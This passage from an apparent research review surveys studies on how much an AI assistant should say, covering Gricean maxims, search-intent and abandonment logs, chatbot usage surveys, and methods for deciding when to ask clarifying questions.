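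In the other study, 35 people read the scenes without the list of options and wrote down three goals the asker might have in each. Of their suggestions, 42% were specific to the situation, like the errand for a friend, 35% were about getting the item itself or a substitute, and 17% were about finding out what was available. The rest fit none of these categories. GPT-4o-mini's suggestions were plausible but clustered around the requested item, and the more specific ones tended to concern the asker's own preferences, such as a dietary restriction.

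The researchers based that comparison on their own reading of the model's suggestions and gave no percentages for the model, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025. If the gap is real, it matters for how much to answer. Someone who wants veggie pizza for herself may be happy with a veggie burger, while someone fetching it for a friend might rather hear when the pizza will be available again.

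### Beliefs that a question carries

Questions about health often depend on beliefs the asker never states. In *Pregnant Questions*, Srikanth, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) collected 500 questions about pregnancy and infant care and asked health experts to identify the assumptions and implications in each one. Their leading example is "Is there a good non-dairy baby milk I can supplement for my newborn?" Recommending a brand would answer the question but would be dangerous, because newborns need human milk or a dairy-based formula.

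The questions came from users of a health app the team had built (200), from Reddit (200) and from a public set of Google searches (100). Experts wrote down the beliefs behind them, GPT-3.5 merged these into a single list, and other experts checked each belief against trusted medical sources. This produced 2,727 beliefs, between five and six per question. About a quarter were false or open to dispute. The share was highest for the Reddit questions, at 31%, but the team had looked for Reddit threads where a commenter corrected the asker or claimed medical expertise, so that figure is probably too high for Reddit as a whole.

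Meanwhile, six experts wrote answers to all 500 questions. They came from a different part of the expert pool than the people listing beliefs, so they decided for themselves what to address. The team then took 100 true beliefs and 100 false or disputed ones and checked whether the answers addressed them. Most did. The experts were more likely to address a belief if it was false, but they also addressed many true ones. Their answers were fairly short, averaging about four sentences for the app's questions and under seven for Reddit's.

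The questions more often hinted at false beliefs than assumed them outright. For example, "Which immunity injections can I skip for my baby?" assumes that skipping some is fine, while "Is it sufficient if my baby takes most immunity injections?" only suggests it. An assistant that looks for assumptions in a question's grammar would catch the first but could easily miss the second.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether addressing these beliefs improves an answer. They gave GPT-3.5 the experts' list of beliefs for each question and relevant passages from medical websites, and told it to address every belief. Two experts rated the answers for completeness on a five-point scale. These answers averaged 4.45, almost the same as the 4.43 for ordinary answers. When the asker very plausibly held at least one false belief, both experts preferred the answers that addressed it. The researchers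 suspect that on the other questions, having to cover every belief distracted the model from the question.

It seems worth the space to correct a likely mistake, but not to confirm everything the asker already has right. The evidence is thin, though, because the two experts' ratings agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.34) and the scale rewarded completeness with no deduction for length. Finding the asker's beliefs was the hard part for a system of that period. Without the experts' list, GPT-3.5 missed 63% of them, including 71% of the hints.

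### Grading models on Grice's maxims

Researchers have also tested models on the maxims one by one. The simplest design shows a model two answers, one that follows a maxim and one that breaks it. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) borrowed this design from a 1996 study in which children heard two puppets answer a question and pointed out the silly answer. Asked "How do you prefer your tea?", one puppet says "With milk" and the other says "In a cup", which is true but uninformative. In an example of saying too much, the silly answer to "Who is your best friend?" is "My best friend is Peter. He wears clothes."

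The team used GPT-4 to expand the original 25 items to 2,250 and edited the results by hand. They tested eight "BabyLMs", models that learn from roughly as much language as a child hears, and OLMo-1B, a small model trained on far more text. A model passed an item if it gave the better answer a higher probability, adjusted for length. Guessing would get half the items right.

| | Say enough | Don't say too much | Be truthful | Be relevant | Be polite |
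|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLMs, under 10 million words | 48% | 47% | 69% | 61% | 63% |
| BabyLMs, under 100 million words | 58% | 59% | 74% | 70% | 64% |
| OLMo-1B | 76% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Children aged six to seven | 58% | 78% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The models with the least training text performed at chance on both halves of the quantity maxim, though they already spotted most false answers. It makes sense that quantity would come late. "I live on the moon" is odd whoever says it, but whether "in a cup" is too little depends on what the asker wanted to know. The children also found "say enough" the hardest. OLMo-1B did better than them on both halves, so models learn this from ordinary text once they have enough of it.

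I wouldn't rely much on the exact comparison with children, which used eight children and five items per maxim. Recognising a bad answer is also easier than producing a good one, so a model can rank "He wears clothes" last and still write six paragraphs about a phone backup.

*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) graded replies from three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3) to 376,350 questions from 57 Reddit communities tied to seven countries. A model judge decided separately whether each reply followed each maxim. The replies mostly passed on quality, but this meant only that they sounded well explained and suitably hedged, since their facts weren't checked. Their common fault was wordiness. Gemma did best on quantity in 19 of the 21 combinations of country and topic, and tied in the other two.

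The judge is the study's weak point because it was least reliable on the maxims that matter most for proportion. Two people checked 150 of its verdicts on each maxim. Both agreed with it more than 90% of the time on quality, but only 71% and 82% of the time on quantity, and 51% and 73% on relevance. The published violation rates for quantity also combine replies that said too little with replies that said too much. The team capped replies at 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so some may have lost marks because they were cut off.

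### When the listener has to act

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a task in which the listener has to act on the message, so success can be observed directly instead of depending on someone's opinion of an answer. Three "directors" each see one side of a toy-block structure. A "builder" sees none of the sides and has to reproduce the structure from their instructions, following one director per turn. Language models play all the roles.

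Most of the difficulty came from communication. A lone builder that could see all three sides and had a list of legal moves raised the share of correctly placed blocks by about 62 percentage points in 20 turns. When directors gave the instructions and everyone could see everything, the gain was 10 to 16 points. When each director's view was private, the gain was 6 to 9 points, even with a tool that let the builder try out moves first.

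Message length had almost no correlation with whether the next move was correct (−0.008 with either of two builders, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini). The number of details a director got right (colour, size and layer) had a slightly stronger correlation with correctness, at 0.06 to 0.07. The clearest harm came from irrelevant instructions, which directors sometimes kept giving after their own side was finished. When GPT-5.4-mini followed one of these, 65% of its moves were legal and went through, compared with 82% when it followed another director. For GPT-4.1-mini, the weaker builder, the figures were 48% and 73%.

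This fits the view that length is a poor stand-in for proportion, but it is easy to read too much into the near-zero correlation. The researchers measured length relative to each director's own shortest and longest messages. One director never went above 44 words and another reached 601, and the pooled figure doesn't compare one director's lengths with another's. VanderHoeven and colleagues do report that longer messages from the wordiest director tended to go with more failed moves by the weaker builder, but the failures peaked in the middle of that director's range. Across all directors, that builder failed slightly less often after longer messages. The builder also chose whom to follow, so it may have skipped many of the worst instructions. Above all, the reader was a machine, which doesn't get tired or give up halfway through 600 words.

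### What a controlled question can establish

In the telephone calls, the watch question and the second café experiment, the experimenter chose the reason for asking and kept the question the same, so the reason caused any change in the answers. This is hard to establish from records of real conversations, because people with different purposes also word their questions differently. The block-building results don't establish cause in this way either, since nobody assigned the directors long or short messages.

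That control requires a very simple scenario, with only three drinks to mention, whereas an assistant answering the phone-backup question could add any of hundreds of true facts. A scene of a few lines also contains little except the clues that matter, so it shows that people can use a clue but not that they would notice it in a long, messy conversation.

The café customers were also invented. The researchers decided what each one wanted and counted a reply as relevant if it matched, though they did check with other people that the substitutes were sensible. No real customer judged whether an offer of iced coffee or a bare "no" was helpful, so the percentages describe how people answer, which isn't always how they should. The 20% who offered nothing may have been brusque, or in a hurry to finish a four-minute task that paid 60 pence.

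Nobody in these experiments needed to read the replies for a purpose of their own, so the results can't show how much extra material is too much. To find out, an experimenter would need to randomly assign answers of different lengths to askers with a real choice to make, then measure how long they spend reading and whether they choose well.

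## What searchers and chatbot users want: logs and user studies

Search engines had to work out how much people wanted long before chatbots did, usually from only a few words. Their logs record what people typed and clicked. Unlike the customers in the café experiments, these people were real and had purposes of their own. But the logs don't record those purposes, so researchers have to guess them, and their guesses differ a good deal.

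### Three kinds of search

*A taxonomy of web search* (Broder, 2002) sorts queries by intent, using data from the search engine AltaVista. A user who enters a *navigational* query, such as "american airlines home", wants to reach a particular site. A user who enters an *informational* query wants something to read on one or more pages. A user who enters a *transactional* query wants a site where they can do something, such as shop or download a file.

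Broder used two methods to estimate how common each kind was. In 2001 he surveyed random AltaVista users through a pop-up window about what they were trying to do. About one in ten responded, giving 3,190 usable replies. He also read and classified 400 queries from the log.

| | Survey | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 24.5% | 20% |
| Informational | about 39% | 48% |
| Transactional | about 36% | 30% |

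Both columns are rough estimates. Broder couldn't find a simple survey question that separated transactional searches from informational ones, so he estimated the split from 200 users' descriptions of what they wanted. People who answer pop-up surveys also aren't typical, since under 1% of their queries were sexual, compared with about 12% in the log. He called inferring intent from the query "usually a wild guess".

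Later counts gave different results. Rose and Levinson (2004), in *Understanding user goals in web search*, replaced the transactional class with a broader "resource" class, for people who want to obtain or use something on a page, not just learn from it. They sorted AltaVista queries by hand and put roughly six in ten in the informational class, a quarter in the resource class and the rest in the navigational class. *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries* describes software that classified more than 1.5 million queries and labelled over 80% of them informational. People may have searched for different things on different engines, but the sorting rules probably explain much of the range from 39% to over 80%. Broder, for example, counted whatever queries were left over as informational.

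Knowing that a query is navigational is almost enough to decide how much to return. A textbook page from the Stanford NLP Group gives the example of someone looking for the airline Lufthansa, who wants its home page as the first result and isn't interested in other documents about it. The target of a transactional query is also fairly clear, though the user may want to compare several shops.

Knowing that a query is informational helps very little in deciding how much to answer. "Scoville heat units" (a measure of how hot a chilli is) and "San Francisco" are both informational queries in Broder's paper, but a sentence might answer the first, while the second could mean almost anything. Rose and Levinson's subdivisions help somewhat, because they distinguish between questions with a single answer, open-ended questions, and a wish to learn anything at all about a topic. But "How do I back up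 my phone?" would fall into the same subdivision whether the traveller, the novice or the office manager typed it.

Search engines can partly avoid the problem by covering several intents at once. Broder expected the next generation of engines to answer the query "San Francisco" with links to hotels, a map and the weather. Some engines later added panes of clickable options that let users clarify what they meant. People can easily scan a results page and skip most of it, but a chatbot answer that covered hotels, maps and weather in six paragraphs would be much harder to skim.

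### How much text people want with an answer

Kaisser, Hearst and Lowe (2008) studied length directly in *Improving Search Results Quality by Customizing Summary Lengths*. They reported that human judges could predict from a query how long a result should be, and that changing the length affected how good people thought the results were. So a query's wording carries some information about length, even when its class doesn't. But judges predict the length that suits a typical asker, and the office manager isn't typical.

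Lin, Quan and colleagues (2003), in *What Makes a Good Answer?*, tested how much surrounding text people want when the answer is a single fact. They gave 32 students with strong backgrounds in computer science a mock question-answering system that was always right, with answers taken from the World Book encyclopedia. The system could show the answer alone or with the sentence, paragraph or whole document it came from. Afterwards, the students said they liked the paragraph best and the bare answer least. They thought the sentence was barely better than the bare answer. If someone asks when a person was born, for example, "he was born on March 14, 1879" adds nothing to the date.

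They may have wanted more partly so that they could check the answer. In one part of the experiment, each student saw a bare answer labelled as coming from a trusted, biased or unknown source, and could click for more text before accepting or rejecting it. They needed less than a paragraph on average when the source was labelled as trusted, and at least a paragraph otherwise. They accepted nearly 98% of the answers labelled as trusted and about 90% of the rest, although only the labels differed. Some said that they "didn't trust the computer" and wanted to check.

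In the other part, the students had to complete tasks as quickly as they could. Some tasks had several related questions, such as what Marilyn Monroe's real name was and when she was born and died. On these tasks, students who saw whole documents typed less than half as many queries as students who saw bare answers. But they weren't significantly faster, so the extra reading seems to have taken most of the time they saved by typing fewer queries. Many began by typing something like "who was Marilyn Monroe", hoping "to get all the important information all at once".

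These students therefore used extra text both to check the answer and to get ahead on the next question. An extra paragraph from an assistant can help with the next question as well as one from an encyclopedia. It is much worse for checking the answer, because the same model wrote both and the paragraph may repeat the answer's mistakes. A link or a quotation from a source would be a better check.

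The students in this study in effect preferred a short answer given in stages. The answer always appeared separately from the surrounding text or highlighted within it, so they could stop after two words if they wanted to. The questions were also about single facts, and the longest option was often too much for the students, so the study doesn't show that people like longer answers in general.

### Searches that end without a click

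Search companies long treated an *abandoned* query, one after which the user neither clicks nor searches again, as a sign of failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda pointed out in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009) that the results page may already have given the user what they wanted. Someone who types "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate has no reason to click.

The three Google researchers sampled 3,600 queries from the company's 2008 logs, all with no click or further query within 24 hours. They judged how many an ideal results page could have answered by itself, including doubtful cases in the count.

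| Abandoned queries a results page could answer | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits on how many searchers left satisfied. The researchers looked at the pages Google had returned and judged that those pages clearly or possibly met about 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries. Most of the answerable queries were small requests. In the US phone sample, 43% of them sought a local address or phone number and 22% sought a short answer to a question.

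People on phones may want less, since they may only need to check a single fact. But Li and colleagues also mention that opening web pages on a phone was slow and clumsy at the time, so people may have picked questions that the results page could answer, or settled for what it showed. The log would look the same in either case. Phone users' habits also varied by country. Weather made up 18% of the answerable phone queries in China but under 3% in the US and Japan.

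One of the researchers gave a counterexample to their own method. While watching a basketball game, he searched for "iupui", one of the teams, on his phone. Under their rules, this was a navigational query that called for a click, but he only wanted to know which university the letters stood for, and the answer was on the results page.

Asking people why they abandoned a search is more reliable than guessing. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) surveyed people and also collected their reasons at the moment they abandoned a search. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments had nothing to do with whether the searcher was satisfied. The searcher might have been interrupted, for example.

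Outsiders are only moderately good at telling the cases apart. For *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues had judges review 3,895 abandoned queries from a phone assistant. For each query, the judges saw a screenshot of the results and the searches just before and after it. The first two judges agreed 73% of the time on whether the user was satisfied. After dropping queries with incomplete data, the team had 1,565 in which the judges considered the user satisfied and 1,924 in which they did not.

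The team also looked for signs of satisfaction in how people moved around the page. More swiping was associated with slightly lower satisfaction. Total time on the page did not correlate significantly with satisfaction, either in the judges' data or in a laboratory study of 60 people who rated their own searches. That makes sense, because someone who looks at a page for a minute may be absorbed in it or hunting for the one line they need. A program that combined many such signals classified 75% of cases correctly.

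### What people ask chatbots for

Chatbot transcripts contain fuller requests than search logs do, and the most common way of sorting them is coarser than Broder's. In a 2025 study with OpenAI, Aaron Chatterji, Tom Cunningham and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages into three types and found that about 49% were *asking*, 40% *doing* and 11% *expressing*. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) defines asking as seeking information, advice or an explanation, and doing as wanting the chatbot to produce something, such as a translation or code. Expressing covers feelings, opinions and remarks that make no clear request.

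Other researchers have since applied the same scheme to conversations obtained without the company's help. The Australian paper uses a public collection of chatbot conversations called WildChat. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with nearly the same title as the 2025 one, uses conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its researchers chose the scheme because the only descriptions of ChatGPT use across all its users come from the platforms and use these categories. Like Broder's pop-up, donation relies on people who choose to take part, and they may leave out some of what they ask.

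The types also overlap. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) groups 44 categories of request on one platform into task execution, socialising and knowledge exploration. Six of the 44 were too broad or too mixed to assign as a whole. One user asked for "a detailed prompt for generating cinematic portraits of a young man", and the researchers classed the request as knowledge exploration because the user wanted guidance for making pictures later. It looks more like doing under the Australian paper's definitions, since the user wanted a piece of text. Shares from studies with different schemes are therefore hard to compare.

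The distinction between asking and doing helps a little in deciding how much to answer. A request to translate a paragraph or fix a function largely determines the size of the product, but not how much commentary to add. Someone who wants an email corrected may want only the corrected email. For asking messages, which make up nearly half of the total, the size of the answer itself is open. Sorting by topic doesn't help much more. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbots, uses seven topics, including "practical guidance" and "technical help", and the phone-backup question could go under either.

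A user's next message might be better evidence. "Shorter" is about as direct a complaint of over-answering as a log can contain, although some people who type it were happy with the answer and only need a version to paste into a text message. "Tell me more" is harder to interpret. It may mean that the answer left out something the user needed, or that the user accepted a staged answer's offer of more detail, as intended. The students who clicked for more text in Lin and colleagues' experiment weren't necessarily complaining about the bare answer, since the system was designed for clicking.

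Counting turns has the same problem. The Australian researchers calculated the average number of turns for each topic, but a long conversation about code could reflect steady progress or repeated failed fixes.

When a user does nothing after getting an answer, the reason is harder to infer in a chat than in a search. A dissatisfied searcher might try the links on the results page, but a chatbot's answer may contain nothing to click. The transcript can look the same whether the user read all twelve paragraphs of an answer, found what they needed in the first line, gave up halfway, or was a novice who never noticed that something was missing.

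### Satisfaction, confidence and length

In laboratory studies, researchers can control what people see and ask them what they thought of it. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, gave 24 people two chatbots based on GPT-4. One answered immediately. The other first asked three, five or seven follow-up questions, depending on the participant. The study varied the length of the conversation before the answer but didn't control the length of the answer.

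Participants asked both bots assigned questions from Reddit. Earlier raters had judged half of the questions in the pool well suited to conversation, such as "What to do when you are feeling lost in life?", and the other half poorly suited, such as where to watch a particular show. Paid outsiders later read the conversations and rated them too. The table shows the average helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale.

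| | No follow-up questions | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to conversation: participants | 3.57 | 3.44 | 3.86 | 4.25 |
| Suited to conversation: outsiders | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4.08 | 3.89 |
| Poorly suited: participants | 4.39 | 4.07 | 4.20 | 4.17 |
| Poorly suited: outsiders | 4.09 | 3.91 | 4.08 | 3.97 |

On the questions that suited conversation, participants found the seven-question version the most helpful, while people who only read the transcripts found it the least helpful. Participants may have valued being listened to, received an answer whose fit only they could judge, or wanted answering seven questions to have been worth the effort. On the other questions, participants rated the immediate answer highest.

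The samples are too small to support much more than that. Only twelve of the conversations about well-suited questions had seven follow-ups. Participants were more satisfied with these than with immediate answers (4.33 against 3.64), but the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.041), and the study made many comparisons. The outsiders' ratings also seem unreliable. On one scale, they rated whether the bot had requested too little or too much information. The bot that requested none scored 3.5, on the "too much" side of the midpoint and almost level with the bot that asked seven questions. Some raters may have been judging the length of the answer, or giving everything a middling-to-good score.

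The participants' comments are more informative about who wants what. Several said they would choose the immediate answer when in a hurry and the longer exchange when their situation was complicated. One wanted little back-and-forth on simple questions and more on topics they knew little about. If that is common, people need different treatment from one question to the next, so a single saved preference for short or long answers would often be wrong.

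People's ratings can also depend on features unrelated to what they were asked to rate. Rose, Orr and Kantamneni's *Summary Attributes and Perceived Search Quality* reports experiments in which different groups of searchers saw search-result summaries that differed in only one attribute, such as length. Some attributes did not affect the ratings, but changing others produced a halo effect, raising ratings of seemingly unrelated qualities.

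The clearest evidence that length can mislead comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025). They showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The questions were trivia or difficult multiple-choice questions, and the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure of. The models got between 50% and 63% of the questions right.

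In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were correct. In the second, 179 people saw explanations in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, length could hardly have affected accuracy, because the model chose its answer before writing the explanation.

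Most participants lacked expert knowledge of the multiple-choice subjects, so they had to judge the answer largely by how the explanation read. Most people who ask an assistant about something unfamiliar are in the same position. This complicates the earlier case for giving novices more material, because the readers with the most to gain from an extra paragraph are also the least able to tell when it is padding. Difficulty recognizing padding also matters when developers train assistants on raters' choices between answers, because raters often prefer the longer one.

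Steyvers and colleagues also matched the wording of explanations to the model's own estimate of its chances of being right, so that an explanation opened by sounding unsure when that estimate was low. People's confidence then came closer to the truth, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The change narrowed what Steyvers called the "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" (UC Irvine, 2025). But participants only had to estimate a probability, so the study doesn't show whether people who had to act on an answer would have noticed the wording or acted differently because of it.

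## When to ask a clarifying question instead of guessing

When a request leaves something open, an assistant can ask about it before answering. Sometimes the question has more than one meaning. "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" could refer to the men's team or the women's, and the answers differ. In other cases the meaning is clear, but it's unclear how much the asker wants to know. The traveller and the novice mean the same thing by "How do I back up my phone?" but need different amounts of detail.

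Almost all research on clarifying questions tests uncertainty about what a question means, probably because that is easier to score than uncertainty about how much to answer. If a dataset lists the possible readings of a question and the right answer to each, a program can check whether the assistant found the right one. Nobody has an equivalent answer key for how much to answer, although the benchmark YapBench includes vague prompts that call for only a short clarifying question.

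Results about when to ask what a question means apply only partly to when to ask how much to answer, because the wrong guesses have different consequences. An answer about the wrong basketball team is useless, but a short answer to someone who wanted a guide is usually the beginning of what they wanted, and they can ask for the rest. An assistant that is unsure how much to answer therefore tends to gain less from asking.

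### The decision rule

An assistant should ask when the expected gain from the reply exceeds the cost of the extra turn. In van Rooy's notation, with $r$ for a possible reply and $a$ for a possible answer, the gain is

$$\text{Gain} = \sum_r P(r)\,\max_a EU(a,r) - \max_a EU(a)$$

The first term is how well the assistant can expect to do if it hears the reply before answering, and the second is how well it can do by answering now. Asking gains nothing if every possible reply would lead to the same answer.

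How much a clarifying question helps depends on the asker's purpose. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table would probably help more.

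The same rule applies to deciding how much to answer. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that an asker wants only a fact and a 0.3 probability that they want a full guide. The table gives the loss from each response, in arbitrary units, and the expected loss at two levels of confidence.

| Response | Loss if they want the fact | Loss if they want the guide | Expected loss at 0.7 and 0.3 | Expected loss at 0.9 and 0.1 |
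|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Long answer | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Staged answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

If there is a 70% chance that the asker wants only the fact and a 30% chance that they want more, the long answer is the better guess, with an expected loss of 1.4. Asking a clarifying question is better than guessing because it replaces that loss with a loss of 1, but a staged answer is better than either. If the assistant is 90% sure that the asker wants only the fact, the short answer is the best option by a narrow margin.

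With these penalties, asking is never better than a staged answer, which has a penalty of at most 1 for either asker. The short answer is best when the chance that the asker wants a guide is below 1/9, the long answer is best when it is above 3/5, and the staged answer is best in between.

But an assistant can't always answer in stages. It can't send a client the first two lines of an email and offer the rest later, and someone listening to a spoken answer can't skip the part they don't need. When answering in stages isn't possible, asking is best if the chance that the asker wants the guide is between 0.2 and 0.5.

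The example also shows why "ask when you're unsure" is a poor rule. The assistant is most unsure when the two wishes are equally likely, but asking then gains only 1.0, just enough to offset the inconvenience of asking. The gain peaks at about 1.43, when the chance of wanting the guide is two in seven, because giving too little is worse for this asker than giving too much.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a program that decides whether to ask a clarifying question. A language model lists several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. The program then simulates a question, the user's reply and the answer that would follow. It subtracts a penalty for the effort of reading the question and writing the reply, and asks only if the result is still worth more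 than answering now.

One test of REVOIR used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions with several possible meanings. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, two methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. A second test used household cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many.

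The most relevant result for staged answers comes from a version of the first test in which the user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method in that comparison asked more. Answering first and accepting a correction works much like a staged answer, so it makes sense that this option reduces the need to ask. However, all the users were simulated, so none of them missed a wrong answer because they were new to the subject, as a real user might.

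### How people decide

One experiment in *Act or Clarify?* tests how people respond when they are unsure how much an asker wants. Tsvilodub and colleagues showed 125 people scenes such as a customer asking what drinks a bar has. The bar had four or eight drinks, split evenly between two kinds, such as cocktails and soft drinks. The customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one of them. Participants chose whether to list everything, list one kind or ask which kind the customer wanted.

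Being unsure what the customer wanted made people more likely to list every drink when there were four, and more likely to ask a clarifying question when there were eight. The rule predicts this because reciting a long list takes more effort than asking one question.

The researchers fitted a formula to these choices. It uses *expected regret*, which is how far the best available answer falls short, on average, of what the respondent would say if they knew the customer's goal:

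$$P(\text{ask}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3.6(\text{regret} - 0.18)}}$$

If a perfect answer is worth 1, listing four drinks loses about 0.11 and listing eight loses about 0.32. Listing everything is the best answer when the preference is unknown, so these losses are also the regrets. The formula gives about a 44% chance of asking with four drinks and 62% with eight.

Participants chose from prepared replies to an imaginary customer, so asking a clarifying question took one click and kept nobody waiting. They also couldn't answer in stages, such as by naming two popular drinks and offering the full list.

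A second experiment, with 118 people, tested doubt about the meaning of an instruction. In one scene, a friend says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to take various actions, from 0 to 100. Across scenes like this one, ratings for asking were about 20 points higher with two options than with one, but a third option made no further difference. When a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer rather than opening the wrong cabinet, ratings for asking rose by only about 4.5 points. People apparently treat any real doubt as a reason to consider asking, and give less weight to the stakes than one might expect.

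### Models that notice ambiguity and answer anyway

Researchers were ranking clarifying questions by their expected value several years before ChatGPT. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé worked with posts on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. According to M R and colleagues, Rao and Daumé ranked candidate questions by how informative the replies were likely to be.

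Mohammad Aliannejadi and colleagues extended the work to open search queries in 2019 with Qulac, a collection of clarifying questions about ambiguous searches. According to *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026), they found that asking could improve search results. By 2020, Microsoft's search engine Bing was trying out clarification panes that users could click, which takes much less effort than typing a reply. Hamed Zamani and colleagues had also released MIMICS, a large dataset on these panes, by then.

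Chatbots, by contrast, have mostly answered without asking for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of factual questions that lists different readings of the ambiguous ones. Annotators had marked 575 of the 1,000 as ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of those 575. When simply given the questions, no model asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less.

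The gap is large, but the first result may overstate how well the models know when a question is ambiguous. Most were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so some of their success came from calling too many questions ambiguous. The count of direct answers also includes both replies about the men's team alone and replies that cover both teams, though covering both may be best when each answer is a single number. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1, so the 5% figure doesn't describe the assistants of late 2026.

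One of the study's results does concern how much to answer. Su and Cardie sorted the ambiguous questions by type, including one they call scope. Their example is "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", whose answer could be Europe, the Western Front or a single battle. People often cited missing scope as the reason a question was ambiguous. Models' explanations cited it much less often and tended instead to cite a name shared by several people or things. If this is still true of newer models, they will be worse at detecting uncertainty about how much to answer than studies of ambiguity in general suggest.

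### Training a model to ask

Models seldom ask clarifying questions partly because of how developers collect preference data. When a judge compares a clarifying question with a full answer, the question can look worse because it hasn't helped anyone yet. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi addressed this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) by judging a question after the following turn. They simulated users who meant different things by the same request, let each one reply, and preferred the question that best helped the model work out what each user meant. They report that training on these preferences worked better than training on standard single-turn preferences, and that it could also teach a model when asking was unnecessary.

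*CollabLLM* (2025), by Shirley Wu and colleagues, applies the idea to every kind of response. For each candidate reply, a program simulates how the conversation might continue, and the reward depends on how well the whole conversation serves the user's goal. M R and colleagues describe this reward as combining task performance, efficiency and engagement. In principle, this method suits cases where the assistant is unsure how much to say, because a short first answer that prompts one quick follow-up could score higher than six paragraphs the user has to search through. The assistant can learn this only if the simulation accounts for real users getting tired of reading.

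Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price on reading directly. Their assistant can guess one meaning, answer for several meanings, or ask. Its reward is

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions asked} - \beta \times \text{words in the answer}$$

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the assistant's instructions include the two penalties, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If asking would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the assistant should ask when the penalty for asking is 2 points but not when it is 20. If covering a second meaning would add the same 10 points but take 20 extra words, it is worthwhile when the penalty per word is less than half a point.

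The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on simulated conversations with varying penalties for asking questions and for each word. The conversations used AmbigQA and PACIFIC, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. On PACIFIC's ambiguous questions, the trained model averaged a reward of 54, compared with 42 for always answering directly and 45 for always asking. Models that were given only an explanation of the penalties did badly. On AmbigQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked in 24% of conversations when there was no penalty for questions and in 50% when the penalty was highest, though it should have asked less. The later Gemini 3 Flash asked less as the penalty rose, but it gave answers for several meanings in more than half of its conversations, whatever the penalty per word.

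The ambiguity in this study was about what users meant, but the study also penalized each word, so its results are relevant to answer length too. The trained model learned much less about length than about asking questions. When a higher penalty per question made it worth adding or dropping a question, the model made the right change in 45% of cases on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. When a higher penalty per word made it worth changing how many meanings to cover, the model made the right change in only 9% and 14%. Real users don't state a penalty per word, so an assistant would have to infer how much they mind extra words before it could use this skill.

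*CIGAsk*, a method that Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, introduced in September 2026, has separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking a good question. The researchers add both to a reward for the accuracy of the final answer. The first is a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the dataset labels the user's question as ambiguous:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
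|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The second, *counterfactual information gain*, measures whether the user's reply helped. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed:

$$IG = \log P(y^* \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{without reply})$$

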